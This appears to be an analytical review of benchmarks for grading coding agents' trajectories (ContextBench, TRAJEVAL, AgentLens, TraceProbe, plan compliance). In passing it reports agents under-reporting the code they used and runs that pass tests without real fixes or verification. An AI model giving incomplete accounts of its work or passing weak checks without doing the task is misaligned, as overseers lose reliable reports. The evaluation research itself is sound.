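To check that the annotated code includes everything essential, the researchers give GPT-5 only that code and have it write five patches. The context counts as sufficient if at least one patch passes the full test suite. A second annotator then looks for code to remove, and the two annotators agree on a final version. If all five patches fail, two more annotators repeat the tracing and the check, and all three agree on a version. Some gold contexts in the benchmark may therefore never have passed this check. The researchers accept this because GPT-5 can fail on a hard task even when the context is complete.

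A pass is not conclusive either, because GPT-5 might know the project or remember the fix, and *ContextBench* doesn't report how it performs without the context. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on a related task, deciding whether a code change introduces a security flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 75.1% of attempts when it saw the change and the gold context, but also in 27.0% when it saw only the change.

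### Code the agent saw and code it says it used

*ContextBench* records two contexts for each run. The explored context is all the code the agent inspected. The declared context is the code the agent says it used, which it must submit as a list of files and line ranges just before its patch. *ContextBench* calculates recall and precision by comparing the declared context with the gold context.

The usage drop measures how much of the relevant code the agent saw but did not declare. If G is the gold context, X the explored context and D the declared context, then

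usage drop = 1 − |D ∩ G| / |X ∩ G|

An agent that saw 100 lines of the gold context and declared 80 of them would have a usage drop of 20%.

The table shows four models running in mini-SWE-agent. The recall, precision and resolve rates are for ContextBench Lite, a 500-task subset. The usage drop comes from a separate table, where the task set is not stated.

| | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop | Resolve rate |
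|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 19.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 40.2% |

The paper concludes that all four models favour recall over precision. This is true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for lines, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 have higher precision than recall for both files and lines. The two models with higher line recall also resolved more tasks. With only four models, this could simply mean that better models are better at both finding the needed code and resolving tasks.

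The researchers also ran GPT-5 in five scaffolds and found that elaborate search tools did not clearly improve retrieval. Mini-SWE-agent had the highest file precision (70.9%). Prometheus, which searches a graph of the project, had the lowest file precision (33.6%) but the highest resolve rate (51.2%).

The instructions for declaring context may explain some of the difference in precision. Mini-SWE-agent was told to declare only the code it had examined to create its patch, while SWE-agent was told to declare all the source files and line ranges it had examined. An agent that follows the second instruction will declare more irrelevant code, and SWE-agent's file precision was lower, at 53.7%.

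The usage drop is hard to interpret for a similar reason. *ContextBench* treats it as a sign that agents find relevant code and then fail to use it. But the declared context is the agent's own report, written after the work. The timesheet agent might declare only `stats.py`, even though it learned from `report.py` that returning 0 was safe. If `report.py` was in the gold context, the usage drop would rise even though the agent had used that file. So *ContextBench* still relies partly on what agents write about their work.

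Li and colleagues found even larger gaps with newer models. The seven models they tested viewed between 73% and 92% of the lines in the gold blocks but declared at most 36%. Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 86.3% and declared 12.9%. In this benchmark, though, the declared code is part of the result because a security reviewer needs to see the evidence for a verdict, so leaving it out is a fault even if the agent used it. In a bug fix, the user needs the patch, and an incomplete list of sources matters much less.

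### Code that changed and code that had to be read

The reference code in *ContextBench* is much larger than in TRAJEVAL. It averages 4.0 files and about 20 blocks per task, compared with 1.4 files and 2.1 functions in TRAJEVAL. Part of the difference arises because *ContextBench* chose tasks whose fixes were spread over many places.

One of its case studies shows why code that the fix leaves unchanged matters. In the issue requests-1921, Requests, a Python library for communicating with websites, sends the text "None" for a header the user has set to nothing. An agent running in Prometheus looked up how a special dictionary class in the library stores and retrieves items, but not how the class is constructed. It then passed the constructor the wrong kind of object, and 26 tests failed.

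The developers fixed this bug without changing the dictionary class, so TRAJEVAL's reference omits it. If the agent had viewed and edited the function that the developers changed, TRAJEVAL would classify this as an edit-quality failure, even though the agent wrote bad code because it hadn't read something it needed. Some of the 60% to 69% of failures that Kim and colleagues attribute to bad patches could have the same cause. Their results show that capable models usually find the code to change, at least on SWE-bench Verified, but don't show that the models read enough to change it correctly.

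A larger reference would not necessarily solve this. Kim and colleagues also tried one that added the direct callers of each changed function, the functions it calls and the files that contain them. With 11.7 times as many files in the reference, average search recall fell from 75.6% to 29.2% and almost all failures were classed as search failures, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. Adding every function in the changed files was no better. These files contain 102 functions on average, so 94.5% of runs were classed as read failures. Most of this extra code has nothing to do with the bug, and *ContextBench* pays experts to leave it out.

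The experts' reference still includes only enough code to produce a passing patch, which is less than a careful programmer would read. GPT-5 could fix `average_hours` without seeing `report.py`, so the second annotator might remove that file as redundant. An agent that checked the callers and declared the file would then lose precision in *ContextBench* too.

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) uses a third kind of reference, the files an agent needs to read next. For example, an agent may receive a reviewer's comment on one file and have to find the other files needed to address the comment. The file under review doesn't count, because the agent already has it. On 287 such tasks, the agents tested opened none of the reference files in 27% to 35% of cases. Qin and Xie do not test whether missing these files makes the agents' patches fail.

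### Do correct fixes use the same code?

All of these comparisons are less fair if a bug can be fixed in several places. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least two of their models had resolved. In 93.7% of them, all the successful models had changed exactly the same functions. This is strong evidence that TRAJEVAL's reference is reasonable for these tasks. For the new features in RACE-Bench, by contrast, 27.8% of successful runs were not fully aligned with the reference.

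But the 350 tasks are the easier ones, because nobody can compare successful patches for a task no model has solved. Harder tasks may leave more room for different designs. The models may also agree partly because they learned from the same public code, which includes many of the developers' fixes.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In all 350 tasks, the successful models had at least one changed function in common, yet in 0.6% of the tasks, or about two, they changed completely different files. This is impossible if a function is identified by both its name and its file. The program may have compared names alone. Two unrelated functions called `__init__` would then count as the same function, and the true agreement would be somewhat lower than 93.7%.

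However, edit recall was below 0.8 in 106 successful runs (8.6%). Some of these agents changed only a few of the functions that the developers changed, and others fixed the bug in a different file.

Patches can also edit the same place with different code. Gupta and colleagues had each of 21 models attempt every SWE-bench Verified task five times, which produced an average of about 82 passing patches per solved task. Even after they merged patches whose changed lines were at least 90% the same, most patches remained distinct. A reference that lists functions therefore allows much more variety than one that lists lines.

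*ContextBench* also tests whether different fixes need the same code as background. For 82 tasks, the researchers took two or three patches that passed the tests and traced a gold context from each. For each pair of contexts, they divided the amount of code the two shared by the amount that appeared in at least one. The average was 0.95, where 1 means the contexts are identical.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers selected patches that were equivalent in meaning and differed only in how they were written, so they may have left out fixes with a different design. The 82 tasks are also just 7% of the benchmark, and all of them had several working solutions, which the hardest tasks may not have.

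The size of the contexts also raises the figure. The average gold context has about 460 lines. If two patches needed the same 448 lines and 12 different lines each, the overlap would be 448/472, or 0.95, even if those 12 lines were where the two designs differed. A stricter test would use pairs of patches that solve the problem in different ways, have different annotators trace each one, and report the overlap separately for code outside the changed functions.

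## AgentLens: a reference built from many successful runs

TRAJEVAL and *ContextBench* compare sets of files and functions, so the order in which an agent works doesn't affect their scores. If a reference describes a sequence of actions, a grader can check whether the agent read the code before editing it and tested the fix afterwards. *AgentLens*, by Priyam Sahoo and colleagues at Microsoft, builds such a reference for each task by merging several successful runs.

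### Why one successful path is not enough

Suppose a grader uses a single successful run on the timesheet bug as the reference. In that run, the agent searched for `average_hours`, read `stats.py`, created `util.py` with the helper `safe_divide`, changed `average_hours` to call it, and ran the tests. A second agent adds an early return instead, so it doesn't need the helper. Its fix is complete, but it seems to have skipped one of the five reference steps. If the grader had chosen the second run as the reference, the first agent would seem to have done unnecessary work.

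*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects to single-path matching for this reason. Runs can also differ for reasons outside the agent's control. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes an agent that opens a code editor and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in some runs and not others, depending on timing, so an exact comparison with one recording would fail a correct run.

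Sharma and colleagues solve this by merging 2 to 10 successful runs into a graph. They treat a state as essential only if every path from start to end passes through it, so the loading screen becomes optional. A new run passes if it reaches the essential states in order, whatever else it does. With a reference made from three runs, the method correctly classified 25 others, 11 that had passed and 14 that had failed, but all the runs came from one artificial scenario. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents for older adults, also merges several human demonstrations, but it accepts an action only if a demonstrator took it from the same point.

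AgentLens adapts Sharma and colleagues' merging method to coding agents. It compares a new run with whole paths instead of separating essential steps from optional ones.

### Labeling the actions

Before merging the runs, a program gives each action one of four labels:

- Exploration (E): searching, listing or reading files
- Implementation (I): creating or editing source files
- Verification (V): running tests, checking for errors or rereading an edited file
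- Orchestration (O): planning and other bookkeeping

The tool alone often doesn't determine the label, because an agent can do almost anything from a command line. Labeling by tool put 70% to 80% of the steps in the reference into a single category. The program therefore also looks at the command and the history of the run. Reading `stats.py` counts as exploration before the agent edits that file and as verification afterwards, while a text search always counts as exploration. (Other researchers use similar phases to check whether an agent follows a plan in its instructions.)

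Five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 actions to test the program. They agreed closely, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.933. The program's label matched the consensus on 180 of the 192 actions that had one. According to the paper, the program tends to choose exploration in doubtful cases, but the precision and recall figures it reports imply the opposite. The program labeled 63 actions as verification, compared with 55 in the consensus, so it slightly overstates how much agents check their work.

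### Merging runs into a prefix tree acceptor

A prefix tree acceptor is a graph that stores the shared beginnings of several sequences once and branches where they diverge. The two timesheet runs give this one:

```
search → read stats.py ─┬→ add early return → run tests
                        └→ create util.py → edit average_hours → run tests
```

The two runs have nine steps in total, but the graph has only seven because the runs share their first two. Each path from the start to an end is a known successful sequence.

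Agents rarely repeat an action exactly, so AgentLens uses fixed rules, without a language model, to decide when two actions are equivalent. For example, two reads or edits match if they concern the same function or if at least 30% of their lines overlap, and two searches match if their wording is similar enough. Varying the thresholds for overlap and wording had almost no effect on the results.

A strict acceptor recognises only the sequences that went into it. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) cite the computer scientist Mark Gold's 1967 proof that examples of permitted sequences are not, in general, enough to identify the full set. In the timesheet case, we can't tell from the two successful runs whether a third kind of fix would also work.

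Cho and colleagues build a more permissive graph by merging all the points that agents reach by the same kind of action, so it fits nearly every new run. But a run's fit to the graph predicts its success no better than chance, partly because they build the graph from both successful and failed runs. AgentLens uses only successful runs and gives partial credit to runs that leave the known paths.

### A score for separating passes from failures

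AgentLens calculates two scores. The first, f, is meant to separate passing runs from failing ones. It combines four signals, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

f = 0.20 × structural alignment + 0.15 × set coverage + 0.30 × coherence + 0.35 × temporal profile

Suppose a third agent searches for `average_hours`, reads `stats.py`, reads `report.py`, adds the early return and runs the tests.

Structural alignment compares the run with the best-matching path, which is the upper branch. The agent took all four steps of that branch in order, so recall is 100%. Four of the agent's five steps match, so precision is 80%. Structural alignment is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8), or 89%.

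Set coverage is the share of the graph's steps that the agent matched, in any order. Here it is 4 of 7, or 57%. Even an exact copy of the first successful run would match only 5 of the 7 steps, or 71%, because an agent has no reason to take both branches. Each successful strategy that adds a branch lowers the coverage a direct run can reach, which works against the purpose of merging runs.

Coherence measures whether the agent makes steady progress:

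coherence = (p + c) / (p + c + b) × (1 − r/n)

Here p is the number of forward moves between phases, such as from exploration to implementation, and b is the number of backward moves, such as from verification to exploration. The number of moves into orchestration is c, the number of blind retries is r, and the number of transitions from one step to the next is n. The result is multiplied by 100 for use in f.

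| Run | Phases | p | c | b | r | n | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third agent | E E E I V | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2/2 × 1 = 1.00 |
| Looping agent | E I V E I I V | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4/5 × 5/6 = 0.67 |

The looping agent edits too soon, fails the tests, returns to the code, makes a second edit, repeats that edit blindly and then passes. The formula also penalises some good debugging, because an agent that reproduces the crash before editing and then returns to the code makes the same backward move from verification to exploration.

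For the temporal profile, AgentLens divides the run into three equal parts and compares the mix of phases in each part with the mix in the reference. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The signal is one minus the average of the three divergences, so divergences of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 give 0.98. The paper prints 0.92 for this example.

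If the third agent has a temporal profile of 90, f is 0.20 × 89 + 0.15 × 57 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.35 × 90, or about 88.

### A separate score for quality

AgentLens uses the second score, q, to sort successful runs by quality:

q = 0.25 × path coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × phases covered + 0.12 × phase order + 0.10 × structural alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Path coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the agent covered. Phases covered is the share of the reference's phases in which the agent matched at least one step. Phase order measures how similar the agent's sequence of phases is to the reference's. The outcome is 100 for a passing run and 0 for a failing one, so passing adds 10 points.

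A passing run is Ideal if q is at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. Without the 10 points for passing, the Lucky cutoff would be 37. The bonus doesn't change the order of successful runs, but it affects how many fall below a fixed cutoff.

The cutoff of 47 for q was derived from the other score, f. In a pilot study, an f of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones, so the researchers rounded it up and applied it to q. People checked the phase labels, but the researchers report no human ratings of whole runs, so it is unclear whether engineers would put the cutoff between Solid and Lucky in the same place.

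### Lucky Passes

The researchers ran eight models in the OpenHands scaffold on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 2,614 runs. They built references only for tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs. This rule can't explain the whole reduction, because the 13 excluded tasks could have had at most four passing runs each, or 52 in total, and the smaller set has 253 fewer passing runs than the full set.

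Of the 1,136 passing runs that remained, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. AgentLens never includes a run in the reference that it uses to score that run. A decision rule then sorts the Lucky Passes into five categories:

| Category | Description | Runs | Share of Lucky Passes | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | A short run with no verification | 19 | 15.6% | 3.2 |
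| Brute-force convergence | Retries or loops until something works | 42 | 34.4% | 35.6 |
| Incomplete implementation | Few of the reference's implementation steps | 41 | 33.6% | 12.1 |
| Excessive exploration | A long, unfocused search | 5 | 4.1% | 50.4 |
| Divergent but valid | All remaining cases | 15 | 12.3% | 15.5 |

Some of these runs have faults that the resolve rate does not measure. On django-11066, which needed a one-line fix, GPT-4.1 passed the relevant tests at step 43 and then took 57 more steps, mostly rereading the same directories. The run used 2.6 million tokens.

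Other cases are less clear. On requests-1724, GPT-4o located the fault, fixed it, added a test and reviewed its changes in 11 steps, scoring 88. Claude Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit in four steps, did not test it and scored 33. Its path coverage was 12%, which is consistent with matching three steps of a 25-step reference path. If so, only one of its four steps was off the path, and coverage was low mainly because the run was short. A developer might still want the agent to run the tests, but skipping them is a narrower fault than a score of 33 implies.

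"Incomplete implementation" is the least convincing category. The researchers attribute these passes to gaps in the tests, but they assigned the category from the scores and did not write further tests to check the patches. Their example is a run of GPT-5.3-Codex on requests-1724, which created a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the project's source. They say a GPT-4.1 run on the same task made no edit either. Both runs are recorded as passing, although the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests should fail without a fix. Either the logs are missing some edits or the tests passed for another reason. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

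The divergent-but-valid runs show that merging doesn't fully solve the problem of valid alternatives. On sphinx-10323, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix in 14 steps, but scored only 37 because it covered 11.3% of the reference path. The researchers acknowledge that the low score reflects a different approach rather than a bad one. Excluding divergent-but-valid runs lowers the share of Lucky Passes from 10.7% to 9.4%.

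There could be more than 15 valid alternatives, because this category contains only the runs that don't match any of the other four rules. A different fix can easily look incomplete if few of its edits match the reference. Low overlap is also common among passing runs. About 53% had high coherence but low structural alignment, and AgentLens classes these as Solid because the behavioural signals make up for the poor match.

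### Lucky runs waste fewer steps than Ideal ones

The paper describes Lucky Passes as runs with regression loops (where the agent falls back to earlier work), blind retries, missing verification or poorly ordered work, and Ideal runs as low in waste. But regression loops appear in 47.6% of Ideal runs and only 18.0% of Lucky ones. Blind retries are also slightly more common in Ideal runs (44.5% against 39.3%), though when they occur, they waste more steps in Lucky runs (11.4 against 2.7).

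Ideal runs average 13.5 wasted steps across all five kinds of waste, while Lucky runs average 7.4. This is probably because Ideal runs are longer, and they may still waste a smaller share of their steps. But a high q mainly indicates that a run resembles a thorough successful run, not that it was efficient.

AgentLens reports missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but only 57 of the 122 (47%) contain no verification at all. The others counted in the 94.3% must have done some verification, but less than the reference did.

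### How the ranking of models changes

This table lists the models from the highest pass rate to the lowest. The quality scores are averages over each model's passing runs.

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes | Quality | Rank by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 66.2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 67.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 56.7 | 6 |
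| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 56.1 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 54.7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 58.3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 59.2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 63.4 | 3 |

Every model changes rank. GPT-4o moves the furthest, from last to third, although it fails nearly two thirds of its runs. None of these models is current, so the table is more useful as a test of the method than as a guide to choosing a model.

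To check whether GPT-4o ranks highly only because it solves easier tasks, the researchers repeated the comparison on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once. The ranking by quality stayed the same. When they included failed runs in the average of q, GPT-4o dropped only to fourth.

A model might also score higher because the reference includes its own runs. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the references without any runs from the model being scored. Seven of the eight scores fell, by about two points on average, but the ranking by quality did not change. The ranking therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how the models work. However, q rewards resemblance to the reference, so it doesn't measure whether developers would prefer GPT-4o's way of working.

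### Does the score identify good runs?

The researchers tested f by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score with no relation to success and 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly. On the 1,815 runs, f had an AUROC of 0.766.

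This result is limited evidence about quality because the researchers chose the weights to predict passing. They tried combinations in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the pilot set, which had 278 runs on 10 tasks. The final test used different runs, so the weights generalise. But this procedure would give weight to a signal that predicted passing, whether or not it measured good engineering. The weights in q did not come from this search, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them.

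A simpler method, which compares a new run with each successful run and keeps the best match, separates passes from failures better than the merged graph does, with an AUROC of 0.805. The researchers argue that the merged graph is more useful because it can locate where a run leaves the known paths. On astropy-13236, for example, it shows a run diverging at step 8, where the agent edits a file outside both successful branches. This helps with debugging, but aligning a run with its closest successful match could also show where the two diverge.

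The paper's significance tests are hard to accept as reported. In these tests, none of the four signals significantly separates passes from failures on its own, even though their AUROCs range from 0.65 to 0.73. With 1,815 runs, AUROCs that high would be highly significant, so the tests must have used far fewer runs. This weakens the paper's claim that only the combined score works.

### How much depends on the runs chosen for the reference

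The pilot study doesn't show a clear benefit from merging more runs, although doing so should make the reference fairer to valid alternatives. The average AUROC was 0.749 with two merged runs, 0.697 with three, 0.670 with four and 0.777 with five. The rise at five is doubtful because the larger graphs exceeded scoring limits in 10 of the 41 test cases, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

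The choice of runs also matters. For one pilot task, the researchers built references from ten different sets of four successful runs and merged each set in six orders. The average AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 across the sets. The choice of runs explained 64.1% of the variance in AUROC. The order of merging explained the other 35.9%, although it should have no effect and had none in seven of the ten sets. These percentages come from a single task and could be quite different on another.

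The reported 10.7% share of Lucky Passes also depends on which runs are used to build the references. The share fell to 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the references from five randomly drawn runs per task, excluding runs by the scored model. Lucky runs can also enter the references, and leaving them out raised the share from 8.3% to 9.2%. The ranking of the models changed little in these tests, so AgentLens is better suited to comparing models over many runs than to judging a single run.

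A multi-run reference also requires successful runs, so it can't be built for tasks that no agent has solved. Shi and colleagues avoid this requirement by having a language model write several candidate plans from the task description and keeping the milestones that appear in a majority of them. However, some of those milestones may still be unnecessary.

The scaffold may also limit the reference. On a customer-service benchmark, Cho and colleagues found that one graph built from the runs of four models fit each model's runs perfectly, which suggests that the tools and prompts shape a run more than the model does. Every run in the AgentLens study used OpenHands, and the researchers warn that other scaffolds may need different labeling rules before their scores are comparable.

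### Finding problems without a reference

Insight, one part of the TraceProbe framework that Shu and colleagues built for *What Resolve Rate Hides*, needs no reference. It checks a single run for fixed patterns, such as the search loops that were more common in failed runs. It can therefore examine a run on a task that no agent has solved.

One of its results bears on how AgentLens treats verification. On SWE-bench Verified, 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed ones ended without a recognised test or other check after the last edit. Skipping this final check may be bad practice, but it was more common in successful runs there. On SWE-bench Pro, it was more common in failed runs. Five of the eight patterns that Shu and colleagues tested on both benchmarks reversed in this way, while search loops were more common in failed runs on both.

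Converge, the other part of TraceProbe, does use a reference, but only one successful run at a time. Shu and colleagues tested how much the choice of run matters on 435 tasks by switching the reference to the successful run with the fewest steps. The switch changed the verdict on whether two runs worked in similar files in only 0.69% of comparisons, perhaps partly because 93.0% of comparisons already showed a difference in files, which left little room for change. It changed verdicts on how the agents finished their work in 8.7% of comparisons, and verdicts on rewrites and repeated failed actions in 22.1%. A single reference run is therefore a poor standard for judging how an agent revises its code, since successful agents also differ in this.

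## Plan compliance: checking whether an agent follows the plan it was given

AgentLens needs several successful runs before it can grade a new one. The plan in an agent's own instructions can serve as a reference from the start. SWE-agent, for example, instructs the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the source, run tests on the fix and think about edge cases. The scaffold doesn't enforce this plan, so the model can skip steps or change their order. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, measured how closely agents follow it. They also changed the plan to see how the agents responded. (This is not the group that built RACE-Bench.)

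### Turning a trace into a string of letters

The measurement uses two tools from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same first author. The first, Graphectory, turns a trace into a graph in which each distinct action (a command with its arguments) is one node. One kind of arrow joins actions in the order the agent took them. Another kind runs from an action on a directory to an action on a file inside it, or from an action on a file to an action on a block of its code. Repeated actions share a node, so they appear as loops. The graph leaves out the agent's written thoughts.

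The second tool, Langutory, shortens the graph to a string of letters, one for each phase of the work: L for localization, P for patching and V for validation. A subscript gives the number of consecutive actions in a phase. Two SWE-agent runs on the issue django-10973 produced L₅P₅LPV and L₆P. Both resolved the issue, but in the second run the agent submitted its patch without testing it.

Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently labeled the agents' tools and commands. Many of these have several uses, so the final rules also look at the file and at what the agent has already done:

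1. A tool with only one use always gets the same phase.
2. Creating or editing a source file is patching.
3. Creating or editing a test file is localization before the first patch and validation after it.
4. Running Python or a test is also localization before the first patch and validation after it.
5. Searching and reading are localization, except that reading a test file after a patch is validation.

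Other actions, such as submitting the patch, get no letter.

The plan-compliance study splits localization into navigation (N), where the agent finds and reads the relevant code, and reproduction (R), where it writes a new test that fails because of the bug. Validation (V) means rerunning that test or writing more tests. With patching (P), the standard plan is N, R, P, V. Running the project's existing tests is a separate phase outside this plan.

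### Four scores

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases in it, and A the set of phases in the agent's trace. The scores are:

Phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|

Order compliance: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|

Overall compliance: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

Phase compliance is a form of recall. For order compliance, i₁ is the step where the plan's first phase first appears in the trace, i₂ is the step where the second phase first appears, and so on. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these numbers, which is the largest number of phases that began in the right order. Returning to a phase later does not lower order compliance. Phase fidelity falls when the agent does something outside the plan, so it is similar to precision. The overall score is the geometric mean of these three scores.

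In one of the study's traces, the agent spent its first four steps on a reproduction script before looking at the project's code. In the plan's order, the phases first occur at step 5 (navigation), step 1 (reproduction), step 8 (patching) and step 10 (validation). The longest increasing subsequence of 5, 1, 8, 10 has three numbers (such as 1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. In another trace, the agent navigated for three steps, edited the code at step 4 and submitted, skipping reproduction and validation. Neither patch resolved its issue. The table is based on the assumption that neither trace contains a phase outside the plan, and includes the timesheet agent for comparison.

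| Trace | First occurrences of N, R, P, V | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces before navigating | 5, 1, 8, 10 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Skips reproduction and validation | 1, none, 4, none | 2/4 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Timesheet agent | 1, 3, 5, none | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.77 |

If the timesheet agent's command in step 3 counts as a reproduction test, the score correctly reflects that the agent never ran it again after the edit. But running the existing tests lowers the agent's fidelity. A skipped phase reduces the overall score twice, because order compliance divides by the number of phases in the plan, including skipped ones.

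### Eight versions of the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues ran SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and a small part of SWE-bench Pro. The total number of traces is 21,120 in the paper's conclusion but 16,991 in its abstract. The lower figure fits one run of every model and plan on 531 tasks, and two further runs of the standard plan probably account for most of the difference. None of these models is current. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 191 (38%) of the 500 Verified tasks with the standard plan.

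| Plan | Phases in order | Effect on tasks resolved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V | – |
| No plan | None | Fewer for all four models, with small drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small and a large one for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | N, P, V | Fewer for all four, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Validation removed | N, R, P | Many fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3, very few resolved by DeepSeek-R1 |
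| Existing tests added | Existing tests, N, R, P, V, existing tests | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3, very few resolved by DeepSeek-R1 |
| Summary added | N, R, P, V, summary of changes | Little change, except many fewer for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V | DeepSeek-V3 rises from 191 to 196, moderate drops for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
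| Reminders | N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps | More for all four |

Adding a sensible step could still do harm. When the plan required DeepSeek-V3 to run the existing tests first, the long output seems to have led it to fix the test environment instead of finding the bug. The summary came at the end, so it could not interfere with the repair.

The next table gives average overall compliance on SWE-bench Verified, for resolved runs first, then unresolved runs. Each row shows compliance with that row's plan.

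| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
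| Reordered | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Reminders | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

These scores depend on which steps the plan mentions. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often run the project's existing tests without being told to, as most engineers would want. In the reminder setting, whose plan omits these tests, their phase fidelity was between 0.80 and 0.84, about what a run scores for having one extra phase. When the plan included the tests, fidelity was 1.00 for every model.

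A high score also doesn't show that the agent acted on the plan. Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order, and GPT-5 mini followed part of the same sequence. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues attribute this to habits from training. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. To measure how much of an agent's compliance is due to the instruction, one would have to score the agent against the same plan without showing it the plan, then subtract that score from the original.

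On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and plans. The researchers used only the 31 of its 266 Python tasks that at least one model had resolved with the standard plan. The tasks are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. On these tasks, the DeepSeek models often alternated between navigation and patching without reaching validation. Most agents skipped reproduction, so they scored fairly well against the plan that leaves it out.

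### What changing the plan adds to a correlation

With the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified, resolved runs were significantly more compliant than unresolved ones for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). Resolved runs were also more compliant for DeepSeek-V3, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, unresolved runs were more compliant, though not significantly (p = 0.285). At most, these results support the claim that following the plan helps two of the four models, whereas Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that it helps all the agents.

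Even the significant results may not mean that compliance caused success. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the scaffold ended the run. This happened on 349 tasks when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when it added a summary. A run that ends this way completes few phases and produces no working patch, so the same fault lowers compliance and causes the failure. In the table above, only DeepSeek-R1 has a large gap between resolved and unresolved runs. For the other three models, the gap is at most 0.05 in either direction.

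Task difficulty can distort the correlation in the other direction. GPT-5 mini often skips reproducing easy bugs, where the issue may already include the fault's location, and follows the plan more closely on hard ones. Its compliant runs therefore include more of the tasks it was likely to fail.

Changing the plan avoids both problems, because the same model attempts the same tasks with each version. If the model resolves fewer tasks without the plan, and the drop is larger than chance would explain, removing the plan caused the drop.

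But this is the effect of including the plan in the prompt, which can differ from the effect of following it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less than the other models did, yet its performance fell the most when the plan was removed. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suggest that a plan can guide a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't carry out its steps. The results with reminders also suggest this. The reminders raised the resolve rate of all four models but raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so unless the other three models' gains were due to chance, the reminders helped them in a way the compliance score doesn't measure.

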